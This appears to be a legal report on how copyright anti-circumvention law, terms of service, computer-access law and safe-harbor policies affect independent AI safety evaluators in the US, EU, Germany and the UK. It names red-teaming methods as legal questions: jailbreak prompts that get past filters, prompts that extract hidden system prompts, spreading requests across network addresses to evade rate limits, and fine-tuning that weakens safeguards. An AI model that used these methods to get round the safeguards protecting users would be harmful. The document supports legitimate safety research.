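Automated testing could produce much larger claims. If an evaluator sent a hosted model 10,000 prompts and a court found that each one circumvented a lock, the minimum damages would be $2 million. Courts can reduce damages for people who prove they had no reason to know they were breaking the law. They must cancel damages for nonprofit libraries, archives, educational institutions and public broadcasters that prove the same thing. The Boston non-profit probably does not fall into any of these categories.

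Willful circumvention for commercial advantage or private financial gain is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offense. A non-commercial evaluator should not meet that definition, but a company that sells audits has more reason for caution.

### Whether fair use excuses circumvention

Section 1201(c) preserves defenses to copyright infringement, "including fair use". But circumvention is a separate violation, so the provision does not establish that fair use excuses it. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit read the provision as protecting fair uses of a work, not the act of circumventing its technical lock.

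Other appeals courts disagree about whether circumvention must be connected to infringement. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a maker of garage door openers sued a company whose universal remotes bypassed the openers' security code. The Federal Circuit rejected the claim because opening one's own garage neither infringed copyright nor made infringement easier. It warned that a broader reading would let copyright owners use contracts and locks to abolish fair use.

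The Ninth Circuit took the opposite view in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically and evaded Warden, Blizzard's software for detecting such programs. The court found that using the program did not infringe copyright, but it held MDY liable for supplying a circumvention tool because it read section 1201 as giving copyright owners a right to control access that does not depend on infringement.

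Under *Chamberlain*, the Boston evaluator could argue that decrypting a novel for a fair use is lawful because no infringement follows, but that argument fails under *MDY*. Neither decision settled whether fair use could be a defense once an owner had proved a violation, and both concerned companies that supplied tools. The First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, does not appear to have chosen between the two decisions. Without an exemption, the evaluator would be relying on *Chamberlain* without knowing whether a court would follow it.

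#### *Green v. Department of Justice*

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and the engineer Andrew Huang challenged section 1201 under the First Amendment in 2016. Green wanted to study the security of locked devices and publish a book about his methods. Huang wanted to sell a device for editing encrypted video.

In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block enforcement of the law against Huang. It reasoned that the ban on tools concerns what code does, not the ideas it expresses. The court saw no threat to the publication of Green's book because the government had accepted that the book would be lawful.

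In 2024 the court also rejected their broader claim that section 1201 is unconstitutional on its face. They had argued that the ban prevents too much fair use and that the rulemaking held every three years forces people to seek a license to speak. The court found that the law mainly regulates conduct and that they had not shown enough unconstitutional applications to strike it down. An evaluator could still challenge the law as applied to a particular project, but it would have to pay for that case itself.

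### The 2024 request to exempt AI research

In the 2024 rulemaking, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption to bypass locks on generative AI models solely to research bias. HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting security flaws, joined the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy in asking for the exemption to cover research on other harmful outputs too, such as infringing material and sexual imagery. The Council and OpenPolicy also wanted it to cover AI systems that are not generative. A group of academics supported them and suggested calling the work "trustworthiness" research.

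Supporters of a proposed exemption said the existing security exemption might not cover testing whether a chatbot discriminates by race. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of such research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the Copyright Office on such proposals, supported an exemption.

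ACT, an association of app developers, opposed the request, as did the bodies that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption and a coalition called Joint Creators II. They argued that the exemption could reach "any computer under the sun" and that its supporters had not identified the locks they wanted to break. They also considered the exemption premature while lawmakers were still working on AI policy.

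The Copyright Office narrowed the request to programs in hosted generative AI systems that researchers test without the operator's permission. The record contained no evidence that locks had hindered tests on downloaded models, and researchers favored Meta's open models because nobody could close their accounts. The supporters' draft would have required the operator's permission, so it would not have helped the researchers who couldn't get it.

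The Office thought the research was probably lawful under copyright law, but refused the exemption for two reasons.

#### Providers would still control the systems

The first reason was that section 1201 did not cause the researchers' difficulties. A provider can suspend accounts, withdraw a model or change it during a test, and an exemption would not stop any of this. In one study, researchers left Baidu's Ernie chatbot out of their main experiment partly because repeated attempts got accounts suspended. They did not report that they would have continued if section 1201 had allowed it.

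NTIA answered that a breach of contract may cost less than a section 1201 violation, so a researcher willing to risk a breach might still be deterred by section 1201. That is plausible, since statutory damages require no proof of loss. But the supporters gave no example of a project abandoned because of section 1201, and the Office would not infer a deterrent effect from general statements.

#### The testing probably broke no lock

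The second reason helps evaluators more than an exemption limited to listed activities might have done. The Office concluded that the main techniques in the record probably fell outside section 1201 altogether:

| Practice | Why the Office thought it was outside the ban |
|---|---|
| Using valid login details in breach of the terms, including on a new account | The user gives the lock the information it requires |
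| Spacing out requests, or using several network addresses, to avoid rate limits | A rate limit makes users hold back; it does not require them to apply information to gain access |
| Writing prompts that get past safety filters | A nearly unlimited range of other prompts passes the filters, and the system processes these prompts in the same way |
| Training a model further so that its safeguards weaken | The safeguards are unlikely to be access controls, and harmless training can weaken them by accident |

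The Office also worried that granting an exemption would imply that similar testing outside its terms was illegal. The Librarian adopted the Register's advice in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson, a senior lawyer at the Office, said the refusal concerned the scope of section 1201, not the merits of the research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning "actually good news". An evaluator could cite that reasoning in reply to a threatening letter from a provider. A court could still disagree, and the Office repeatedly limited its conclusions to the record it had, which was thin.

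#### What remains risky

NTIA agreed with the Office about accounts and rate limits but, unlike the Office, thought that using a jailbreak prompt to obtain a model's system prompt was circumvention. A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that many providers add to every conversation and train the model not to reveal. NTIA's argument is stronger here than for other jailbreaks because the safeguard protects an identifiable text, probably written by a person. The Office's view still favors the tester, but prompts that extract hidden instructions carry more legal risk than prompts that test for dangerous advice.

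Breaking into an account system, rather than logging in with valid details, could clearly violate section 1201 and other laws. So could decrypting a program or a protected work on one's own computer.

Suppose a phone app contains an encrypted model, and an evaluator has to decrypt the app's code to test it. The security research exemption may cover a search for a flaw that exposes users' private messages, but it is much less certain to cover a search for racial bias. NTIA asked the Office to interpret "security flaw" broadly enough to include at least some biased or infringing outputs. The Office declined because nobody had requested an expansion of that exemption and because research into such outputs was distinct from security research.

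### The 2027 rulemaking

The next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office published its proposed rule, which groups the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must submit their first comments by 7 December 2026, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026).

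The exemption for security research looks safe for now, because the Register of Copyrights intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists the exemptions for good-faith security research and both exemptions for text and data mining as up for renewal, and Gayed confirms that the notice supports renewing all three.

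It is less clear whether AI research is one of the ten classes. Gayed names six: captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, two concerning video games, and repair. None of these is AI research, but he does not name the other four, so one of them could be. The deadline for proposing new exemptions was 24 August 2026, so anyone who missed it will generally have to wait for the next cycle.

If AI research is among the proposed classes, its supporters will need better evidence than in 2024. They would have to identify a lock, the protected work behind it and a project that section 1201 prevented. An encrypted model on a phone would be a stronger example than a hosted chatbot. They would also need to submit the evidence in the first round of comments, because the Copyright Office does not accept new evidence with the replies.

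The medical device dispute shows the risk of relying on temporary exemptions. Philips and a trade association for device makers opposed renewal, and the association submitted sworn statements from company executives. Supporters must now prove their case again, even though on 1 September an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a challenge to the exemption. A project that takes longer than three years may lose its permission before it finishes.

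### Anti-bot systems and the SerpApi cases

Two lawsuits filed in late 2025 concern a kind of barrier that evaluators often meet. Google introduced SearchGuard in January 2025 to stop automated programs from collecting its search results. It sends the visitor's browser a small test, which an ordinary browser passes without the user noticing. Google sued SerpApi, a company that sells search data, for disguising its automated queries as human ones.

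On 20 July 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's claims, as PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) reports. She held that SearchGuard did not control access to a protected work when a results page contained no copyrighted material, and dismissed that part of the claims permanently. For pages that displayed images Google had licensed, the company had not alleged facts showing that the images' owners had authorized SearchGuard. Techdirt's *dmca 1201* quotes her order, in which she notes that Google described SearchGuard's purpose as preventing automated access to its results.

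She allowed Google to revise its claim about the images. Google filed an amended complaint, and SerpApi (2026) asked the court on 24 August to dismiss that complaint as well, with a hearing scheduled for 29 September.

The ruling should help evaluators who test hosted models. Text that a model generates without human creativity probably has no copyright, so a bot check that guards only such text does not protect a copyrighted work. If a model's answer contains a passage from a novel, the provider would need to show that the novelist or publisher had authorized the check. The same argument applies to filters that stop a model from repeating protected books, because a provider that added one on its own initiative could not easily claim to have had the copyright owners' authority.

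However, PPC Land reports that the judge ruled against SerpApi on some points, finding Google's description of the circumvention adequate and accepting that someone other than a copyright owner can sue.

A New York court was more receptive to a similar claim by Reddit, which sued SerpApi and the AI company Perplexity for getting past SearchGuard to collect Reddit posts from Google's results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that the court let most of the section 1201 claims proceed. Reddit had described licensing terms that required Google to protect its content, and the court held that this general authority was enough. The court also rejected the argument that a barrier cannot control access if human visitors can see the same page, comparing SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents.

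The New York decision weakens part of the Copyright Office's 2024 analysis. The Office had relied on an Indiana case in which a website blocked traffic from certain internet providers. The court there found that the block did not effectively control access because users could reach the site by other routes. After *Reddit*, an evaluator that uses many network addresses to disguise automated tests as human visits cannot be confident that a court will reason the same way. The risk grows as publishers license their books to AI companies, because the licenses may require those companies to block unauthorized access. An evaluator that logs in openly and uses the provider's official programming interface faces much less risk under either case.

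### The EU rule on locks

Article 6 of Directive 2001/29 requires EU member states to prohibit the circumvention of technical measures designed to prevent acts that the right holder has not authorized. The prohibition applies to anyone who knows, or has reason to know, that they are circumventing such a measure. In *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), the Court of Justice held that this protection extends only to measures against acts that need the right holder's authorization, and that it must be proportionate.

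A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb is probably not a protected lock, since explaining that does not require a copyright owner's consent. A filter that blocks song lyrics is harder to classify. No EU court has decided whether a prompt can circumvent either kind of filter.

#### The researcher must ask first

Article 6(4) of the directive requires states to ensure that right holders provide the means to use certain exceptions, but the directive does not give researchers a right to break locks. Right holders may first offer a solution voluntarily, for example by supplying an unlocked copy. If they do not, the state must take "appropriate measures".

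This duty has several limits:

- It applies to only seven of the exceptions that states must otherwise choose whether to adopt. Scientific research and public security are among them, but quotation is not.
- The user must already have legal access to the work.
- It does not apply to works that people obtain online, on demand, under agreed contract terms. This could exclude many e-books.

Directive 2019/790 extends the duty to both TDM exceptions and does not apply the carve-out for online works to them. The Berlin non-profit can therefore demand usable copies of e-books it bought online if it meets the conditions for TDM.

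Under section 95b of Germany's copyright act, an eligible researcher can enforce the duty by suing the right holder for the means to use the exception. Contract terms that exclude this right are void, and a right holder that refuses can also be fined up to €50,000. But section 95a still prohibits breaking a lock without the right holder's consent, and doing so for anything beyond private use can be a crime.

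The Berlin evaluator should therefore write to each publisher before it starts. For 40 locked e-books from 15 publishers, that means 15 requests, and a single refusal could lead to a lawsuit that outlasts the project. The directive sets no deadline for a reply. An American university researcher who qualifies for the TDM exemption can decrypt the same books the day they arrive. The Boston non-profit cannot decrypt them under that exemption or compel the publishers to help.

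#### The separate rule for software

The EU treats locks on computer programs differently. The software directive requires states to provide remedies against people who distribute, or possess for commercial purposes, tools whose only intended purpose is to remove such locks without permission. It does not require states to ban the act of removing a lock.

Recital 50 of the 2001 directive also states that the directive's stricter rules do not apply to locks on programs, and should not prevent people from developing or using the means they need to exercise their rights to test or decompile software. German law excludes programs from section 95a. An evaluator in Berlin may therefore be able to unlock a program on its own computer without asking the developer, as long as the copying and testing stay within the rights to test or decompile. The evaluator does not have to show that it is looking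 for a security flaw.

| Situation | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| University researcher with encrypted e-books | May break the lock under the TDM exemption | Must ask, but can sue if the publisher refuses |
| Non-profit research group with encrypted e-books | No exemption | Must ask, but can sue if the publisher refuses |
| Search for security flaws in an encrypted program on one's own device | May break the lock under the security research exemption | Probably may break it, within the rights to test and decompile |
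| Search for bias in the same program | Probably no exemption | Same as for security flaws |

Under German law, the answer for software depends on whether the locked item is only a program. In *Nintendo*, the Court of Justice applied the stricter 2001 directive to video games because they also contain graphics and sound that copyright protects separately. An AI app might likewise put a model and recorded voices, illustrations or licensed text behind one lock. A developer could then argue that the stricter rule covers the whole package. If that argument succeeded, the evaluator would have to ask the developer before breaking the lock.

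## Terms of service, computer-access law and promises not to sue

In step (a) of its project, the non-profit sends prompts to a hosted model to see whether the model gives dangerous instructions. The non-profit copies no novels and decrypts nothing, so copyright law has little to do with this step. The provider can still close the non-profit's account, sue it for breach of contract or argue that it used the provider's computers without permission. A copyright exception does not protect the non-profit against any of these actions unless another rule extends the exception to them.

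### What providers' terms forbid

These restrictions applied in late 2025. Providers revise their terms often, so an evaluator should save a copy of the version it accepts.

| Document | Restriction | Room for research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's terms of use | Users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" or reverse engineer the service | The ban on reverse engineering gives way where the law prohibits such bans |
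| Anthropic's usage policy | Users may not jailbreak a model to obtain harmful output | Anthropic can authorize it in advance |
| Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI | Users may not get around safety filters | Google may make exceptions for "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations" |

Google's exception looks a little like fair use, except that Google decides what qualifies.

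Comparing models on a fixed set of questions is usually less of a problem, but publishing the scores can still cause trouble. Google Cloud's service terms have allowed customers to publish benchmark results only if they include all the information needed to repeat the test. An evaluator that withholds its test passages for copyright reasons might breach that condition, although a list of the passages' editions, positions and hashes should largely meet it.

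The provider's quickest response is to close the account. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was testing whether its image model copied existing works. The artist lost hundreds of dollars because Midjourney gave no refunds, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Of the seven companies studied, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed evidence of an appeals process.

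#### Suing over the criticism

A provider that sues for breach of contract normally has to prove a loss. The price of a few thousand prompts is small, so the provider might instead seek damages for losing customers who left after reading the evaluator's report.

In 2023 X Corp., the owner of the social network X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had collected posts and published reports on hate speech. X Corp. alleged a breach of its terms of service and sought millions of dollars for lost advertising. Judge Charles Breyer, in California, dismissed the case in March 2024. He concluded that X Corp. wanted to punish the group for its speech and could not use a contract claim to recover losses that the speech had caused. X Corp. appealed.

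Breyer relied partly on a California statute that protects defendants against lawsuits targeting speech and lets them recover legal fees if they succeed. The Massachusetts equivalent is narrower and protects petitions to government. The Boston non-profit might therefore be better off if the provider sued in California, the forum that many AI companies' terms specify.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

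#### The EU rule and its gaps

Article 7(1) of Directive 2019/790 prevents contracts from overriding Article 3, the text and data mining (TDM) exception for research organizations. It also protects the exceptions for digital teaching and preserving cultural heritage, but not Article 4, the TDM exception that anyone can use. This omission is consistent with Article 4's opt-out, which a right holder can sometimes exercise by contract.

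The override has limited use against a hosted model's terms. Suppose a model's answer contains a page from a novel, and the terms forbid automated saving of answers. The Berlin evaluator can argue that saving the page is part of its mining and that the ban is unenforceable to that extent. The provider could reply that an evaluator who breaches the terms no longer has lawful access. Accepting that reply would defeat the purpose of Article 7(1), since any provider could then restore a void ban by making it a condition of access.

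A term that bans jailbreaking does not conflict with Article 3, which permits copying and extraction, because the term controls which prompts a customer may send.

*Ryanair*, the case about flight data, created another gap by leaving the owner of an unprotected database free to restrict its use by contract. Most model answers are probably not protected by copyright, so by the same reasoning an evaluator has no copyright exception to rely on, and no accompanying rule that overrides conflicting contract terms. The provider may then be able to restrict the use of those answers by contract more than a publisher can restrict the use of a novel.

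Section 307 of the German Civil Code voids standard terms that unreasonably disadvantage the other party, and it protects organizations as well as consumers. The Berlin evaluator could argue that a blanket ban on safety research is such a term. A provider would answer that it needs the ban to stop criminals, and might also argue that the contract's choice of foreign law excludes section 307. The ban would be easier to defend if researchers had an accessible way to get permission.

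#### US preemption

In the US, the question is again whether federal copyright law preempts the contract claim. Two website disputes show how preemption might help an evaluator.

In *ML Genius v. Google*, the lyrics website Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions into search results. Genius had varied the apostrophes in some songs to spell "red handed" in Morse code, and the same pattern appeared in Google's results. Genius did not own the songs, so it sued for breach of its terms, which banned commercial copying. In 2022 the Second Circuit held that copyright law preempted the claim because a promise not to copy the lyrics was not meaningfully different from a copyright in them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

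In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, X sued a company that collected public posts from its platform and sold the data. X's users own their posts, and X holds only a non-exclusive license. In May 2024 Judge Alsup dismissed X's claims, including those for breach of contract. He reasoned that enforcing the ban on copying in X's terms would let X create a private copyright system that conflicted with the balance Congress had struck. X's claims about access to its computers failed because it had not alleged any real harm to its servers.

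The two courts used different tests. The Second Circuit compared Genius's claim, which rested on a promise not to copy, with the rights listed in the copyright statute. Alsup asked whether enforcement would obstruct the statute's purpose, a test that can also protect copying of material that has no owner.

Under either decision, the Boston evaluator has a reasonable argument against a term that forbids it to save or publish a model's answers. Neither decision helps it much against a ban on jailbreaking, because copyright gives nobody the right to control what questions a customer asks. In Massachusetts the provider would also cite *Bowers*, in which the court enforced a license's ban on reverse engineering.

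### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access to obtain information. Violations can be crimes, and anyone who suffers a loss of at least $5,000 in a year can generally sue.

Providers once had a strong argument that breaking a website's terms violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The First Circuit suggested in *EF Cultural v. Zefer* (2003) that a website could make automated collection of its pages unauthorized by explicitly banning it.

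The Supreme Court narrowed the statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had used his valid login to look up a license plate for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, despite his improper purpose. A person exceeds authorized access by entering areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders. The Court worried that the government's broader reading would criminalize an enormous amount of everyday computer use.

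Under *Van Buren*, an account holder who sends a forbidden prompt in step (a) is probably misusing access it already has, which the CFAA does not punish. But the Court left open whether a written policy can put an area off limits or only technical barriers can. If a policy is enough, a provider could claim that hidden instructions or stored training text are off limits.

An earlier case, *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), is closer to safety evaluation. Researchers planned to create fake profiles on hiring websites, in breach of the sites' terms, to test the sites for discrimination. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., held that this would not violate the CFAA.

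The risk increases after a provider tells the evaluator to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company that kept accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter did so without authorization. An evaluator that opens a new account after a ban could face the same claim. The Copyright Office's view that opening a new account does not circumvent a lock would not settle that claim, because that view concerned section 1201 rather than computer-access law.

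#### The Justice Department's charging policy

In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability", in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to promote security or safety.

Trying to extract other users' messages fits this definition, but counting a model's racist answers may not, because a biased model can still be secure. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. CyberScoop reported in 2026 that HackerOne was trying to give AI safety researchers similar protection through industry commitments, which suggests the department had not clearly extended its policy to them.

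Congress has not passed a law that protects outside evaluators either. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not for AI safety research. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a 2025 bill, would protect employees and contractors who report dangers, but not independent evaluators.

### Computer-access law in the EU

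Directive 2013/40 requires EU member states to criminalize intentional access to an information system "without right" where the person infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Recital 17 in its preamble is helpful to evaluators because it states that a breach of terms of service should not lead to criminal liability when the breach is the only basis for calling the access unauthorized.

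An evaluator in Berlin that logs in with its own details and sends prompts therefore has a good defense. The defense is less certain if a prompt gets past a safety filter. The filter usually restricts what the model writes, and the evaluator already has permission to use the system. But if a prompt exposes another customer's data, a prosecutor could argue that the evaluator overcame a barrier to part of the system.

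German courts have been strict about such barriers. A programmer investigating a fault for a client found a password in software from the company Modern Solution and used it to open a database containing other merchants' customer data. After the exposure became public, a court in Jülich fined him €3,000 in January 2024, and his appeal failed. The Justice Ministry proposed an exemption for security researchers later that year, but the governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass it.

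Since 2023, a Belgian exemption has protected people who look for vulnerabilities without intent to defraud or cause harm, do no more than necessary, and promptly report their findings to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity center. Researchers may not publish the findings without the center's consent.

That last condition could be a problem for an evaluator that aims to warn the public. Like the American policy, the exemption was written for security vulnerabilities. It would also give an evaluator little protection if a provider sued in California.

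### What a safe harbor has to promise

Since the law leaves so much to the provider, Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbor would stop the company from suing, and a technical safe harbor would protect the researcher's account. Each promise deals with a different threat:

| Threat | Proposed promise |
|---|---|
| Circumvention claim | The company will not sue under section 1201 |
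| Computer-access claim | It considers the research authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws |
| Contract claim | It waives terms that would forbid the research |
| Claim by someone else | It will make known that the researcher acted in good faith |
| Suspended account | It will make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers, offer an appeal and restore accounts it suspended by mistake |

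In return, the researcher tests only the systems the policy covers, avoids disrupting them, reports flaws promptly, and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A researcher who comes across private data must stop, report it, and delete any copies.

One objection to promises not to sue is that criminals will say they are researchers. Such a promise can still work because a court can check afterward whether the person followed the rules, and a criminal who never reported anything would fail. Protecting a researcher's account this way is harder because a provider's monitoring system has to react to a request for bomb instructions before anyone knows what the user will do with the answer.

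The proposal therefore offers companies two options. In the first, universities or non-profits review researchers in advance, issue them access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. In the second, the company suspends accounts as it does now but offers a transparent appeal, ideally with independent review. Advance review lets testing continue without interruption, though companies could choose only friendly partners.

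A company that offers a safe harbor also can waive only its own rights. An AI agent that browses the web during a test may enter websites whose owners have offered no safe harbor. The company's promise also would not bind the novelists in step (b) or prevent the state from prosecuting.

### What companies have promised

Many early safe harbors let the company decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues found in early 2024 that Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision. Researchers can hardly rely on a promise that the company alone may interpret. Most early safe harbors also covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to accounts.

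After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its promise not to sue to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The word "academic" makes it unclear whether the promise covers safety research by a three-person non-profit.

In February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. A typical policy, issued by IBM (2025) the same month, closely follows the Justice Department's definition, so it covers security flaws. It also requires researchers to avoid harming IBM as well as the public. That requirement applies to how they test, so a critical report should not breach it, but a cautious evaluator would want IBM to confirm this.

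HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026, a standard text that companies can adopt to authorize good-faith testing of their AI systems. HackerOne also has an older statement for security research. According to CyberScoop, the new text is meant to cover AI safety and research into unintended behavior, which company policies had often left out.

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* gives another reason for a company to authorize research explicitly. Some privacy laws are vague about what counts as a reportable data breach, and written authorization may help distinguish a researcher's test from a reportable breach.

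A standard promise not to sue saves evaluators from interpreting a different policy for every company. But it protects them only from companies that have adopted it, and evaluators still have to check which of each company's systems it covers.

### The EU code of practice

The EU has gone further in asking developers to accept outside testing. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's safety and security rules, which apply to the most advanced models.

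The code provides for outside testing in two situations. Under Appendix 3.5, companies must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model as part of their own risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions, which apply when the company has already shown that the model is comparably safe or could not find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators can receive access to things ordinary customers cannot use, such as the model's internal activations and a version with few safeguards. They need relevant expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

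The code also covers research after a model's release, which matters more to the Berlin non-profit. Companies publish criteria for choosing external evaluators and give the chosen ones free access. They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or publishing the findings, which covers both lawsuits and account suspensions.

An evaluator keeps this protection if it does not:

- deliberately disrupt the service without permission
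- deliberately misuse confidential user data
- create a significant risk to public safety
- use its findings to threaten the company or others

It must also follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days, which is shorter than the usual 90-day confidentiality period in security research.

This comes close to the safe harbor that researchers asked for in 2024, but three limits matter:

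- It protects evaluators the company has accepted, so a company can still refuse a critic who does not meet its criteria.
- It concerns systemic risks. The code names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Testing for dangerous instructions can fit, but testing for memorized novels probably does not.
- Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

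The code also does not clearly give evaluators a right they can enforce in court. An evaluator's main recourse would be to complain to the European Commission, whose enforcement powers over these companies start on 2 August 2026, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A company that signed to gain what the Commission calls "more legal certainty" would have a reason to avoid such a complaint.

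### The UK's list of authorized testers

Some tests expose evaluators to a risk of prison, and no company can waive criminal liability. An evaluator who asks an image model for sexual images of children may create one, which is a serious crime in the UK even if the purpose is to check a safeguard. Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, a "legitimate reason" is a defense to possessing or showing such an image, but not to making one.

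Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the law either blocked companies from this testing or exposed them to significant legal risk. Developers therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed.

Parliament responded with a closed list of permitted activities outside copyright law. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State create a defense for people whom the government has individually authorized to test technology. They may investigate whether a tool was made or adapted to produce prohibited material, or can be used to do so.

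#### Who may test, and on what conditions

The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes child abuse images online, as possible testers. The Act does not limit authorization to these groups, so an independent evaluator could apply. The government can also authorize its own staff.

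Regulations may attach conditions to an authorization, impose fees and let the Secretary of State suspend or withdraw it. They may also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to breach a condition. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reported plans for an expert group to work on protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks and supporting researchers who might find the work distressing.

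The defense can cover only offenses listed in section 112. For England and Wales, these come from twelve provisions, which also deal with extreme pornography and intimate images of adults. The list does not include copyright infringement or unauthorized computer access. An authorized tester would still need the provider's permission to test a hosted model in ways its terms forbid.

#### Why a general fairness defense would not serve

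Under fair use, a court judges copying after it has happened, which is tolerable when money can remedy a mistake. Here the image would already exist by then, and a leak could not be undone. Offenders could also claim they were testing a model, and a jury would have to decide whether to believe them.

Honest testers would also gain little from such a defense. A charity is unlikely to ask its staff to risk prison on the chance that a jury will find their work fair. Authorization settles the question before testing starts and lets the government check the tester's security first.

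The same Act shows that Parliament does not always require advance permission. It creates an offense of making or supplying tools that generate fake intimate images of people, with a maximum sentence of three years. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The case for checking testers first is stronger for child abuse images, because the test itself may produce the material that the law bans.

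Advance permission also gives the government a lot of discretion. Both houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but not the individual authorizations. In the *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, the Home Office explained that testers may change over time and that it wants to authorize new ones promptly. A Scottish Parliament committee sent questions about the power to the Scottish and UK governments in early 2026.

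#### Present legal status

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only give the Secretary of State power to create the defense by regulations. The government does not appear to have made those regulations by early December 2026. If it has not, nobody can yet rely on the defense, and an evaluator who creates a prohibited image can still be prosecuted. A defense written into the Act itself could have applied as soon as it came into force.

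### The non-profit's hosted-model test in Berlin and Boston

The Berlin evaluator should first ask the provider for access as an external evaluator under the EU code, which covers research such as testing whether a model explains how to make a chemical weapon. If the provider has signed the code and accepts the application, the evaluator has a promise that protects its account and report. The Boston evaluator should also apply, since many of the same companies have signed, and check whether the provider has adopted HackerOne's AI text.

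If the provider refuses and both evaluators proceed with ordinary accounts, they will probably breach its terms, and neither the EU's TDM exception nor fair use changes that. The provider can close their accounts mid-test. It is less likely to win substantial damages, especially if its only loss comes from customers who read the report, but defending even a weak claim could be expensive for three people.

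Criminal liability is unlikely in either city if the evaluator uses its own login, stays out of other people's data and does not request illegal images. In Berlin, recital 17 supports this view, but the Jülich case shows the risk of using a password or opening a database that the test happens to expose. In Boston, the evaluator can rely on *Van Buren* until the provider tells it to stop. After that, it should get legal advice before opening another account.

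Written permission is therefore more useful to either evaluator in step (a) than any copyright exception. It should name the model, allow prompts that defeat safeguards, protect the evaluator's account and set a date after which the evaluator can publish without the provider's approval. An evaluator that cannot get permission could run the same prompts on an open-weight model whose license allows testing. It would avoid the risk to its account but learn nothing about the filters that protect the hosted model's users.

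## Evidence on predictability, deterrence and research output

A lawyer can tell the Boston non-profit which arguments it could make in court, but the non-profit would also like to know how often those arguments succeed and how likely it is to be sued. Legal scholars have counted the results of American fair use cases, and other researchers have compared how much research countries publish under different copyright laws. There is much less evidence about AI evaluators, and most of it comes from their own accounts.

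### How often fair use succeeds

*An Empirical Study of U.S. Copyright Fair Use Opinions, 1978-2005* (Beebe, 2008) covers all 306 reported federal opinions from those years, in 215 cases, that made substantial use of the four fair use factors. Beebe recorded how the judge decided each factor and the defense as a whole. He later extended the count through 2019, for a total of 579 opinions from 435 cases.

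Judges found fair use in 40.2 percent of the 579 opinions and rejected it in 44.9 percent. In the rest, they left disputed facts for trial or gave a mixed ruling. The results varied with the stage of the case. More than half of the opinions dealt with summary judgment, in which a judge rules without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute.

| Stage | Opinions | Found fair use | Rejected it |
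|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an early injunction | 85 | 33.7% | 66.3% |
| Summary judgment, only the defendant asked | 103 | 71.8% | – |
| Summary judgment, only the copyright owner asked | 72 | – | 80.6% |
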